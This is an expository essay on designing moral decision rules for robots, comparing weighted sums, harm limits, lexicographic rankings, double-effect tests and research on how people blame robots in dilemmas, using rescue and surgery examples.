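A robot may forecast the results of every option correctly and still need a rule for choosing between them. Suppose a rescue robot finds a man pinned under rubble. It can wait for the fire brigade, drag him out immediately, or clear the rubble piece by piece and ease him out. Waiting causes no immediate harm, but his trapped leg gets worse by the hour. Dragging him tears the leg but frees him fastest. Careful extraction hurts less and takes longer. With invented scores, the options look like this:

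| Option | Immediate harm | Later harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Drag him out | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Extract him carefully | 3 | 30 | 33 |

A robot that minimises the total drags him out. If the designer forbids more than 5 points of immediate harm, the robot can't drag him, so it extracts him carefully. Another robot follows a *lexicographic ranking*, an order of aims in which a lower aim counts only when options tie on every higher one. If its highest aim is to cause no harm now, it waits, because waiting is the only option that scores 0 for immediate harm.

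Compared with the plain sum, the limit adds 8 points of total harm and the ranking adds 35, all of it to the man himself. The limit reduces his immediate pain by 7 points but adds 15 later, while the ranking reduces it by 10 and adds 45 later.

Such a limit can still be worthwhile if the forecasts are unreliable. If the man has a spinal injury that the robot can't see, dragging him might do 25 points of immediate harm instead of 10, bringing the total to 40. The robot with the limit would then have chosen better, provided careful extraction didn't also aggravate the injury.

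A designer can also get all three answers from a weighted sum that multiplies immediate harm by a weight *w*. Dragging then scores 10*w* + 15, extraction 3*w* + 30 and waiting 60. The robot drags him if *w* is below about 2.1, extracts him if it is between 2.1 and 10, and waits if it is above 10.

However, weights can't always reproduce a limit. Suppose careful extraction led to 50 points of later harm instead of 30. It would beat waiting only if *w* were below 3.3, and at those weights dragging would be better still. No weight would therefore make the robot choose extraction as a compromise. A limit of 5 would, because it rules out dragging, and extraction totals 53 points of harm to waiting's 60.

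### Adding everything up

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) describes a design for a household robot, the Utilibot, that uses a sum to choose its actions. The design is based on utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. The robot would mop floors, make tea and clean worktops while a wearable sensor sent it the owner's heart rhythm, blood pressure and other vital signs. If it detected a stroke, it would call the emergency services, offer an aspirin and give oxygen through a mask.

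In this design, one probabilistic network estimates the person's health, and another estimates the dangers in the home, such as the chance of a fall on a wet floor. A third adds the robot's possible actions and the utility of their outcomes. A planner then converts the three networks into a Markov decision process and computes the policy with the highest expected utility.

This lets the robot count harm that comes later. Spraying cleaning fluid on a bowl of fruit hurts nobody at the time, but someone may eat the fruit that evening. Cloos therefore has the robot learn to link spraying food with the poisoning that might follow.

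Utilities run from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. Cloos argues that this avoids arbitrary numbers, because the best blood pressure for a human is a biological fact. But converting a reading into a utility still requires judgement. Cloos suggests −800 for a temperature of 104°F (40°C). If that figure is taken literally, the robot would accept almost a 90 per cent risk of death to spare someone that fever, since 0.9 × (−1000) + 0.1 × 1000 = −800. Most people recover from such a fever, so −800 is far too low.

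A sum can also leave out a harm that the designer hasn't thought of. Cloos describes the emergency measures as "non-threatening", but aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, which only a brain scan can rule out. The robot would need to include the probability of a bleed to tell whether the aspirin was worth the risk.

A more general objection to sums is that enough injuries can outweigh a death, just as three bumps outweighed a fall in the consequence engine. If an injury scores −100 and a death −1000, a robot would let one person die to prevent eleven injuries. Lowering the score for death to −1,000,000 only raises the number of injuries needed to 10,001. An infinite penalty for death would prevent this trade, but the robot could then never accept the slightest extra risk of death. It couldn't drive someone with a broken wrist to hospital if staying at home was any safer.

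This objection is strongest when different people suffer the harms, because nobody experiences all eleven injuries, and weaker when everything happens to one patient. People accept a small risk of dying under anaesthetic to get rid of hip pain, so they do trade pain against a chance of death. A sum can represent that choice reasonably well if the weights come from the patient.

### Limiting the whole policy

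Instead of putting every harm into the sum, a designer can build what Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, call an ethically compliant autonomous system. The robot does its task as well as it can while obeying a moral principle:

maximise V^π subject to ρ(π).

V^π is the value of a policy for the task, such as making a journey quickly. The moral principle ρ is a test that each policy either passes or fails. Svegliato and colleagues keep the two separate because a small change to a robot's reward can change its behaviour a great deal, and because with a single reward the designer would have to convert moral requirements into the same units as the task.

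The test covers the whole policy, whereas a module that checks one action at a time can approve a first step that causes problems later. In surgery, a robot using this test could detect before the first cut that it had no acceptable way to finish the operation.

Svegliato and colleagues offer three kinds of test, each loosely based on an ethical theory:

- The designer lists forbidden states, and the policy must have no chance at all of entering one. They call this divine command theory. If "artery damaged" were on the list, a surgical robot could never operate, because every operation carries some risk of damaging one.
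- The designer lists duties and sets a penalty for neglecting each one. The expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance. This version follows the theory of *prima facie duties*, under which a duty binds unless a weightier one overrides it.
- The robot may take an action only if a person acting as a moral example took the same action in the same state. This stands for virtue ethics. In a state that no example covers, the robot has no permitted action.

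The test with a tolerance is the closest to the limit of 5 in the rescue, but it only limits an average. A robot could pass the test by dragging the man out with a probability of 2/7 and extracting him carefully with a probability of 5/7. Its expected immediate harm would be exactly 5, and its expected total would be 30.7 instead of 33. But two out of every seven people it rescued would suffer 10 points of immediate harm, twice the limit. To protect each patient, the limit has to apply to each rescue separately.

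The method's limit also becomes weaker later in a plan. The total penalty is defined without a discount factor, but the method calculates it from state visits, giving later visits less weight. Neglecting a duty late in a plan therefore uses up less of the tolerance than neglecting it early. This is a serious flaw for a robot that may hurt someone at the end of a long treatment.

### The price of morality

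Svegliato and colleagues define the *price of morality* as the most that the moral principle can reduce the task's value from any state:

ψ = max over states *s* of |V(*s*) under the best policy − V(*s*) under the best policy that passes the test|.

In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein use the largest difference because an average over all states could hide a large loss in a few of them. In the rescue example, which has only one starting state, the difference is 8 for the limit and 35 for the ranking.

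Svegliato and colleagues measured the price in a simulated city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. The car could drive at the limit, or 10 miles per hour above or below it. Each road had a 20 per cent chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. Without a moral principle, the car took the shortest route and drove above the limit. The table gives the price on three routes, as a percentage of the value of that unrestricted policy:

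| What the car had to do | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| Never exceed the limit, and stay below it near heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Keep its duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Keep its duties, with a tolerance of 9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Copy cautious drivers, and avoid highways and places full of students | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

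The car that copied cautious drivers lost exactly as much task performance as the one with the longer list of forbidden states. This makes sense because the cautious drivers never entered any of those states. The ethical theory behind a test matters less than which actions the test allows.

With a tolerance of 9, the car used this tolerance on the first road. When there were few pedestrians, it chose at random between driving at the speed limit and above it, which is the same loophole as in the rescue.

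These prices depend only on driving time. Svegliato and colleagues don't estimate how many injuries each restriction would prevent, so the table doesn't show whether avoiding the school and the college was worth a price of 94 per cent. In an earlier paper, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein simulated a robot crossing a library without being too loud or getting too close to people. The robot took a longer path, at a price of 15.2 per cent.

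Keeping to a limit on harm mostly makes a car or a library robot lose time, but it could leave the man under the rubble with further damage to his leg. If a designer counts a patient's recovery as part of the task and the pain of treatment as a moral matter, no amount of recovery can justify exceeding the limit on pain. A medical robot would therefore need a higher limit when the patient has more to gain, and setting it would require weighing pain against recovery, which the limit was supposed to avoid.

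Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether engineers find limits easier to use than rewards by asking seven experts in planning and robotics to program the simulated car both ways. The rules allowed the car to commit a lesser violation, such as speeding when there were few pedestrians, at most once per trip on average, and never allowed it to speed near heavy pedestrian traffic. Every policy the experts made by setting duties and a tolerance was as fast as the rules allowed, while most of those they made by adjusting the reward either broke the rules or were needlessly slow. The experts took an average of 24 minutes with the duties and 45 with the reward.

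The result is plausible, but the task favoured the new method. "At most once on average" is already a limit, so the experts could enter it almost directly, whereas with rewards they had to find a penalty that produced it. If the instructions had been to speed only when it saved at least three minutes, rewards would probably have been easier to use.

### When no policy passes

Sometimes no policy available to a system satisfies the moral principle. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system *unrealizable* and advise its developers to reconsider the moral implications. The developers may then change the model or the ethical requirements if they judge the change safe.

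Nashed and colleagues consider it an advantage that a system can fail in this way, because the failure gives engineers a reason to ask whether a robot should do the job at all. They simulated cars merging from two lanes into one, where a car with the right of way could let another in or keep going. Under one moral principle, based on the Golden Rule, the car could not make any other driver worse off by more than a set tolerance. When they added a risk of accidents, no policy met this requirement at tolerances below 0.50. At 0.50 and above, the car never let anyone in, so a designer who raised the tolerance just to get a working program would have ended up with the least considerate policy.

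They also tested a utilitarian principle, which requires the car to choose an action whose total value for all drivers is within a tolerance of the highest possible. Some action always has the highest total, so this version always produced a policy. The car let other cars in at tolerances below 1.8 and never did so at 3.8 or above.

Discovering in the office that a system is unrealizable is a helpful warning, but at a collapsed building it is a problem. If the rubble is slipping, each of the rescue robot's three options may do more than 5 points of immediate harm. Switching itself off wouldn't help, because that amounts to waiting. The robot needs a fallback, such as choosing the option that exceeds the limit by the least or passing control to a firefighter.

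### Harm that the robot later repairs

A limit on immediate harm treats temporary and lasting harm alike. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of condition. A "dont-disturb" condition that is true at the start must stay true after every step of the plan. A "restore" condition that is true at the start may become false along the way but must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise.

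If "the skin is unbroken" were a dont-disturb condition, a surgical robot could not perform any surgery. As a restore condition, it lets the robot cut as long as it closes the wound. "The appendix is in place" could also be a restore condition without preventing an appendectomy, because the goal is to remove the appendix.

Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb conditions above the robot's goal, and the goal above restore conditions. In their main example, a program is told to free up disk space, but a dont-disturb condition forbids it to delete any file that isn't backed up on tape. The program can either find another way to make space or copy the file to tape first. If neither is possible, it must refuse the order.

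A restore condition never makes the program refuse a goal. The planner first works out how to reach the goal without considering the mess, and then adds steps to clean up. If it can't clean something up, it drops that step and carries out the rest. This is sensible for a program that might leave a file uncompressed. But a surgical robot has to put closing the wound ahead of removing the appendix, and if it planned in this order, it could begin an operation without any way to close the wound.

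Planning in two stages can also cause avoidable damage. Weld and Etzioni describe a goal that either of two actions could achieve, one of which makes a mess that can't be cleaned up. The planner may pick that action because it hasn't considered tidiness yet. Similarly, a surgical robot might choose a route to the appendix that permanently damages a nerve, although a safer route was available.

Their conditions are also either true or false, with no measure of how bad a harm is or how long it lasts. A plan that caused three weeks of severe pain would satisfy a restore condition if the pain had stopped by the end of the plan. Weld and Etzioni recognise that some changes are irreversible and that some plans must use things up. They suggest a further condition that would make a robot use as little of a resource as possible. In surgery, this condition would favour the shorter of two incisions.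 They note, however, that finding the plan that uses the least might mean examining every plan.

Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, give partial credit for repair. Their robot first minimises

harm caused − harm repaired + ε × harm repaired,

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Among the policies that tie for the lowest result, it chooses the one that does the most good. Without the last term, a robot that hurt someone and fully repaired the damage would score the same as one that never hurt anyone. Their example has three policies, with scores here for an ε of 0.1:

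| Policy | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |

The robot prefers blue to green and green to red, even though red does the most good. Stojanovski and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would never do harm as a means to a greater good.

The same order would prevent a robot from ever performing an appendectomy. Even if the robot made only one cut and repaired it perfectly, its harm score would be 0.1, compared with 0 for leaving the patient alone. The appendicitis wouldn't count against leaving her alone, because the robot didn't cause it, and the researchers leave the repair of existing harm to future work. Her recovery would count only as good, which the method uses just to break ties. The method also gives every moral value equal importance, so an action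 that promotes one negative value counts the same whether it leaves a bruise or kills someone.

### Turning a ranking into a reward

A ranking becomes less extreme if the designer treats small differences as ties. If the rescue robot ignores differences of up to 5 points in immediate harm, waiting and careful extraction tie at the top. The robot then compares the two on later harm and extracts the man.

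However, most learning programs need a single reward, so a designer may have to translate the ranking into weights. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) starts with two separate rewards, one for the task and one for ethics. A model with several rewards is called a *multi-objective* MDP. The ethical reward subtracts 1 each time the robot breaks a norm and adds up to 1 for a praiseworthy action. The robot should never break a norm and should earn as much ethical reward as possible. Among the policies that achieve this, it should pick the one that does best at its task.

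To turn this into a single reward, they use

R = task reward + *w* × ethical reward

and look for the smallest *w* that makes every best policy for the combined reward follow the ranking. They want the smallest weight so that the robot's situation stays as close as possible to the original task.

In their example, a robot on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another robot, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The robot loses 1 point of task reward for each step before it arrives and earns 1 point of ethical reward for using the bin. If using the bin added three steps to the journey, the robot would learn to do so only if the ethical reward's weight, *w*, were above 3, ignoring discounting.

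A weight that gives the same choice as the ranking in one situation may not do so in another. In the rescue, any weight above 10 on immediate harm matches the ranking, and the robot waits. Suppose a new tool lets the robot free the man while causing 1 point of immediate harm and 20 of later harm. The weight would then have to be above 40 to keep the robot waiting. Engineers would need to recalculate the weight whenever the robot's options changed if they wanted it to keep matching the ranking. In this case, the man would be much better off if the weight didn't match the ranking and the robot used the tool.

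Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that the robot can always avoid breaking a norm and be as praiseworthy as possible at the same time. They set aside true moral dilemmas because they see good arguments for each option. Their ranking also puts all praiseworthy actions ahead of the task, so if the supply of rubbish were endless and the robot earned a point for each piece, it might never complete the task.

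### Learning which reason comes first

Weights make it hard to see how a robot will resolve a conflict. Dargasz (2025) makes this criticism of rewards in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, and adds that using them means assuming that only consequences matter. Fixed rules would be easier to inspect, but Dargasz objects that they commit the designer to duty-based theories, which are also contested.

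Alternatively, a robot can work from reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action. In the thesis's main example, a robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge. It has a reason to rescue anyone who has fallen into the river and a reason not to push off anyone standing on the bridge. These reasons conflict when a person on the bridge blocks the way to someone who is drowning, because rushing past may knock the first person into the water.

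The robot learns its reasons, and their priority, from feedback on particular cases. If it walks past a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells the robot that it had a reason to try to rescue them. The robot adds this reason to its list and applies it from then on. The judge can also correct the order of two reasons. In practice, the judge might be a group of people with a stake in how the robot behaves, but in the thesis's experiments it was a program with fixed rules.

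Once the robot has identified its obligations, separate parts of its software carry them out. One rules out prohibited actions, such as pushing someone off the bridge. Another, a neural network, has learned to perform a rescue. In simulation, a prototype learned reasons from the judge's feedback and acted on the resulting obligations.

This makes the robot's priorities easy to check and correct. It also makes the robot behave consistently, because the same morally relevant facts always lead to the same obligations. But the order of priority doesn't depend on how likely or serious each harm is. Suppose that waiting for the bridge to clear lowers the drowning person's chance of survival from 95 to 90 per cent, while rushing has a 50 per cent chance of knocking the other person into the river. A robot that had learned to put rescue first might rush anyway. Dargasz discusses this problem and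 proposes that future work use expected outcomes to rank reasons.

For surgery, ranking "treat the patient" above "don't cut the patient" would be just as crude, because it would justify major surgery for a minor complaint. The robot would need narrower reasons that specify the size of the harm and the benefit, and the judge would have to provide many more cases.

### Testing ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 simulated dilemmas for testing whether learning programs follow a ranking. All are variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it and kills fewer. The robot can move around a grid, pull levers and push people, and it earns a reward for reaching its goal.

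A "morality chain" ranks the norms in each dilemma. Rosen and colleagues convert the ranking into weights so that a noticeable improvement on one norm outweighs all lower-ranked norms combined. If the smallest difference that counts is 0.01, the three lowest norms have weights of 1, 200 and 20,200.

In one dilemma, five people die if the robot does nothing. If it pulls a lever, three die on a side track, and if it pushes a bystander in front of the trolley, only the bystander dies. With two norms and the weights above, the scores are:

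| Robot's action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

If avoiding personal harm ranks first, saving two lives raises the score by only 0.002. A robot can therefore score 0.995 out of 1 even if five people die. Anyone using a score like this to judge a robot needs to see the result for each norm separately.

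Rosen and colleagues tested several learning programs on 14 combinations of ranking and dilemma. One program learned from a weighted sum, the task reward minus a multiple of the moral cost, and had the best score every time, between 0.786 and 0.996. Constrained policy optimisation, which was designed to keep the moral cost below a limit, scored between 0.470 and 0.906. A program that learned from the task reward alone did much worse, scoring at most 0.520.

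This doesn't show that weighted sums are morally better than limits. The benchmark scores each robot with the same weights used to calculate the moral cost during training, which favours a program that minimises that cost directly. Rosen and colleagues also call the adjustment of that program's reward "expert", so a less careful designer might get worse results.

In two dilemmas, a robot that moved at random scored higher than the one with the limit, by 0.955 to 0.849 and by 0.818 to 0.792. In both, the ranking put avoiding personal harm to humans first. A robot moving at random probably doesn't push people very often, so it can do well on that norm without having learned anything.

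The training cost also has a loophole, because breaking a norm such as "do not push" adds to it only the first time in each run. A second push adds nothing under that norm, although any further deaths still count under the norm against harming people. A care robot trained this way might learn that after grabbing a patient's arm once, it can keep doing so without further penalty.

The results also show that a limit used in training may not hold in the finished robot. Svegliato and colleagues could calculate a policy that was certain to pass their test because they had a complete model of a small simulated city. A program that learns by trial and error only estimates how much harm a policy will cause, so it may settle on one that exceeds the limit. A robot that learns how to handle patients would still need a separate check that blocks forbidden actions, like the one in Dargasz's design, or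 a physical cap on its force.

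## Harm as a means, and choices that turn out badly

Weighted sums, limits and rankings compare how much harm each action does, but not whether the harm helps bring about the benefit. Suppose one care robot bruises a man's arm while pulling him away from a falling shelf, and another frightens him with a lie so that he does his exercises. A designer might give the bruise and the fright the same score. Many people would still object only to the lie, because the fright is what gets him to exercise, whereas the bruise does nothing to save him from the shelf.

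Under the *doctrine of double effect*, a harm may be permissible as a side effect of a good act but not as the means to it. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* gives the standard example of two bombers. One attacks a weapons plant, knowing that the blast will also kill children at a school. The other attacks the school. Both missions kill the children and weaken the enemy equally, but under the doctrine only the first might be permissible.

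### Five conditions a program can check

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a software library that tests a robot's possible actions against several ethical principles. Its version of double effect permits an action only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The robot intends no bad consequence.
3. The robot intends at least one good consequence.
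4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

The designer first writes a small causal model that lists the actions, their consequences, the utility of each, what the robot intends, and which events cause which. To check the fourth condition, the program switches off a bad consequence in the model and recalculates the rest. If a good consequence then disappears, the bad one was a means to it.

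In one of the library's examples, an elderly man, Mr Smith, won't exercise. His robot considers telling him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The lie would give him a false belief (−1), but that belief would motivate him to exercise, which would make him healthy (+5). A utilitarian robot would tell the lie. But when the program removes the false belief, Mr Smith doesn't exercise, so the lie breaks the fourth condition.

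The library also includes a trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert the trolley from five people towards one. If the program removes that one death from the scenario, the five still survive, so the death is a side effect and the program permits the diversion.

In a third, more surprising example, a boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three people by throwing the heaviest person overboard. The program permits this because he would otherwise drown with the others, so throwing him out doesn't count as the cause of his death. By the same reasoning, if a patient would certainly die without surgery, a robot whose operation killed her would not count as having caused her death. A designer would need another rule to discourage careless surgery on dying patients.

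The program also can't apply double effect to inaction, because in these models inaction has no direct consequences to test. The doctrine therefore doesn't cover a robot that stands still while a patient falls, so the robot needs a separate duty to help.

### The incision and the push

Lindner and colleagues don't model surgery, but an appendectomy has almost the same structure as the lie. The operation causes a wound, the wound lets the robot reach the appendix, and removing the appendix makes the patient healthy. Without the wound, the appendix stays in. The table adds this operation and a push away from a falling shelf to two of the library's own examples:

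| Action | Harm | Result with the harm switched off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | One person dies | The five still survive | Permitted |
| Lie to Mr Smith | He holds a false belief | He doesn't exercise | Forbidden |
| Remove an appendix | The patient has a wound | The appendix stays in | Forbidden |
| Push someone clear of a shelf | Her arm is bruised | The shelf still misses her | Permitted |

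The last two verdicts depend on which event the designer labels as the harm. In the consequence engine's worked example, where a robot bumps into a woman to stop her walking into a hole, the score of 4 applies to the collision, which is what stops her. If the model uses that score, the harm is the means of the rescue, and the program forbids it. If the designer applies the score to the bruise instead, the program permits the rescue.

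A designer can make surgery pass the test in the same way, by scoring the opening in the abdomen at 0 and the pain and the scar at −1 each. Neither the pain nor the scar helps to cure the patient, so both become side effects. This describes surgery fairly, since surgeons would gladly avoid both. Surgery also passes if the designer counts a correct incision as no harm because the robot's role permits it.

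However, the designer could also get the program to permit the lie by scoring the false belief at 0 and assigning the penalty to Mr Smith's loss of trust when he finds out. The program applies the fourth condition exactly, but the designer has already determined the result by choosing which consequence counts as harm.

The library can also handle uncertainty about what people value. In a version of the earlier problem about baking a cake or killing people, the robot starts undecided, then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing. Because it assumes these signals are right 80 per cent of the time, it still assigns a 20 per cent probability that double effect permits killing. A surgical robot that learned about harm this way would need far more evidence, or some fixed values, before anyone let it operate on a patient.

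### Checking a whole plan

An operation takes many actions, and judging them one at a time can give the wrong answer. Cutting the skin brings no benefit until the robot removes the appendix several actions later, so the cut, judged alone, fails the fifth condition before the question of means arises.

Judging each action separately can also make a robot too permissive. Suppose a care robot turns off the corridor lights to save power, and a confused patient becomes frightened as a side effect. The robot then opens her bedroom door, and she hurries back to bed. Each action might be acceptable on its own. But if the robot planned both so that fear would drive her back to her room, it used her fear as a means.

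Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore extend ethical principles from single actions to plans and study how much computation the judgments require. Their slides for a 2018 talk of the same title include two simpler principles. "Do no harm" forbids anything that leads to negative consequences, which would rule out both the appendectomy and the push. "Do no instrumental harm" makes an exception for unintended side effects, so it would allow the push if the bruise was a side effect.

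### Adding time and intention

The comparison of good and bad consequences also needs a time limit, because a surgical wound hurts for days while good health can last for years. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) add up the utility of an action's effects at every moment up to a horizon *H*. The total must exceed a margin γ (not a discount factor here), which they set to 0.5 in their tests.

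Suppose an operation causes 3 points of pain a day for ten days and adds 1 point of health a day from the start. After 30 days the total is 30 − 30 = 0, and the operation fails this condition. After 31 days the total is 1, and the operation passes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine. This is true of the conditions on intention and means, because the program has to check more effects. But a longer horizon can make the net benefit condition easier to meet, and probably would for most medical treatment.

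They tested the doctrine on two trolley problems in which two people are in danger. In one, the robot can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill a third person. In the other, it can push that person in front of the trolley. Each death scores −1. The program permitted the switch and rejected the push, matching people's judgments in earlier research. Although it used fewer than 40 logical statements, simulating the switch took 1.1 seconds and checking for a harmful means took another 0.49. That is too slow for a robot deciding whether to catch someone who is already falling.

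Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for means also works much better when one person is harmed to benefit another than when the same person is harmed and benefits. The program deletes all its information about the people and objects involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. In the trolley case, if the program deletes the third person, throwing the switch still saves the other two, but pushing that person doesn't. In surgery, the patient is both harmed and helped. If the designer writes the benefit as "the patient is healthy", deleting the patient deletes her recovery too, so even an accidental bruise counts as a means to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the test becomes unintuitive when the good and harmful effects involve the same object.

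They sketch another test for ordinary planning software. A harm counts as a means if one action in the plan requires it and a later action produces the good effect. This test can count harms that contribute nothing to that effect. Suppose a robot plans to give a patient a painkiller, which it may do only if she is in pain, and then remove her appendix. Under this test, her pain counts as a means to her recovery.

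Under their version of the doctrine, whether an action is permissible also depends on the robot's intentions. They imagine two self-driving systems with the same utilities and the same choice between hitting a human and hitting a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the first acts permissibly, although both cause the same harm. A verifier therefore can't approve a system based only on its behaviour and utilities, and asking the system what it intends would mean relying on its honesty.

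According to Information Philosopher, Tim Scanlon and Jonathan Dancy have debated whether an action's permissibility depends on the agent's intentions at all. Engineers have a practical reason to care about intentions, because the car that places a positive value on killing dogs will probably steer towards the next one it detects. But a network trained on recordings of surgery, like the one that removed rabbits' appendices, has no list of intentions for anyone to read.

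Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave two other problems for later work. Their program can't represent uncertainty, and it can't check whether the robot would rather have avoided the situation, which they count as a further condition of the doctrine.

### When the same person is harmed and helped

An appendectomy is plainly permissible, so a test that forbids it needs either a different model or a different rule. One possible rule is that a harm may be the means to a benefit if the same person receives both. This would distinguish surgery, which harms the patient for her own sake, from pushing a man in front of a trolley to save others. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't represent people explicitly, and so can't show whether a harmed person also receives a compensating benefit.

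*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), which restates the conditions of double effect, treats killing as wrong because it ends any chance that the victim will reach her future goals. This account also supports the exemption. Surgery wounds a patient so that she can keep pursuing her goals, so it would be odd to forbid surgery for the same reason as killing a bystander.

Mr Smith's case supports the opposite answer, because the lie also harms and benefits the same person. If that were enough to justify the lie, a robot could deceive him, frighten him or withhold his dinner until he exercised, as long as his health improved enough. Each of these methods bypasses his judgment about how to live, which wrongs him even if he ends up healthier.

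People seem to be divided about whether Mr Smith's robot should lie to him. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) had 30 students discuss four dilemmas with a robot head, which an experimenter secretly controlled. Sixteen wanted Mr Smith's robot to lie and 14 didn't. The median blame was 35 out of 100 for a robot that lied and 10 for one that didn't, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Students mentioned the usefulness of the lie nine times, Mr Smith's own responsibility for his health seven times, and the betrayal of his trust five times.

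Surgery and the lie differ more clearly in consent than in who is harmed. A patient can agree to an incision knowing exactly what the robot will do, but Mr Smith can't agree to the lie as it happens, because knowing about it would spoil it. He could, however, tell the robot in advance to trick him if he became lazy. A designer could therefore let a robot use harm as a means only when the person harmed is also the one who benefits and has agreed to that harm. Someone else would have to decide for an unconscious patient. These conditions wouldn't apply to pushing someone away from a falling shelf, as long as the resulting bruise was only a side effect.

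Wächter and Lindner also added up the blame that different kinds of robot would receive across the four dilemmas. A utilitarian robot would receive 215 points, and one that followed familiar rules, such as not lying, would receive 60. But 150 of the utilitarian robot's points came from letting a child watch a forbidden film and from donating money that a cashier had handed over by mistake. The researchers assumed that a utilitarian robot would allow the film because it would make the child happier. A robot that looked further ahead might refuse because of the child's nightmares and the parent's loss of trust, so the comparison is partly a test of short-sightedness.

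### How people judge a robot that sacrifices someone

The best-known experiments on how people judge robots in moral dilemmas ask them to weigh harm to some people against benefit to others. They don't test whether people think it acceptable for a robot to hurt someone now for that person's own later benefit.

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments, with 316 people in total, using a version of the trolley problem in which either a human or a robot made the decision. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person for the good of several. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that these participants blamed humans considerably more for acting than for refraining, but blamed robots almost equally for either.

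Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, then tested whether the robot's appearance mattered. Participants read about a repairman, a repair robot or an "AI" in a coal mine who notices a train carrying four miners towards a wall. Diverting the train would save them but kill a miner working on a side track. Some participants saw a picture of a mechanical-looking robot and others a humanlike one. Each participant learned that the agent had either diverted the train or left it alone, and then rated the agent's blame on a slider.

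The first experiment had 633 participants. The third, with 423, used a slightly different story, in which the agent could drop a heavy cart in front of the train. The table gives the average blame in these two experiments when participants saw pictures and the story used neutral wording:

| Experiment and agent | Blame for sacrificing one | Blame for letting four die |
|---|---|---|
| First, human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
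| First, mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People judged the humanlike robot and the AI much as they judged the human, blaming them more for acting than for not acting. In the first experiment, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot also disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner". So a designer could change how people judge the same decision by giving the robot a different face, and a manufacturer could do it by rewording the accident report.

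The effect is fragile, as the second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce it. Participants blamed every kind of agent more for acting, by 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot. In the third experiment, the gap between the human and the mechanical robot fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. About a third of participants in the first two experiments also rejected the idea that a machine could be blamed, and many of them set the slider to zero.

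Later studies have had mixed results. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that both Japanese and American participants blamed robots more for failing to intervene. An earlier study by Komatsu and colleagues, described in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, found no difference in how wrong people judged a human's and a robot's choices to be. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a machine.

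People sometimes prefer that a robot save fewer people. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue in which doing nothing wasn't an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern.

Forced medication is closer than the mine dilemma to the trade-offs that care robots face. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* found that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, even when the circumstances and consequences are identical. This reverses the result from the mine, where people gave the mechanical robot more freedom than a human to cause harm. A designer who took the trolley results as permission to override patients would probably get a hostile reception.

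### Looking back from each outcome

A robot can choose well and still harm someone without benefiting them. Suppose it removes a patient's inflamed appendix because the forecast was better with surgery than without it, and she dies of a rare complication. The operation didn't help her, but that doesn't mean the robot should have waited.

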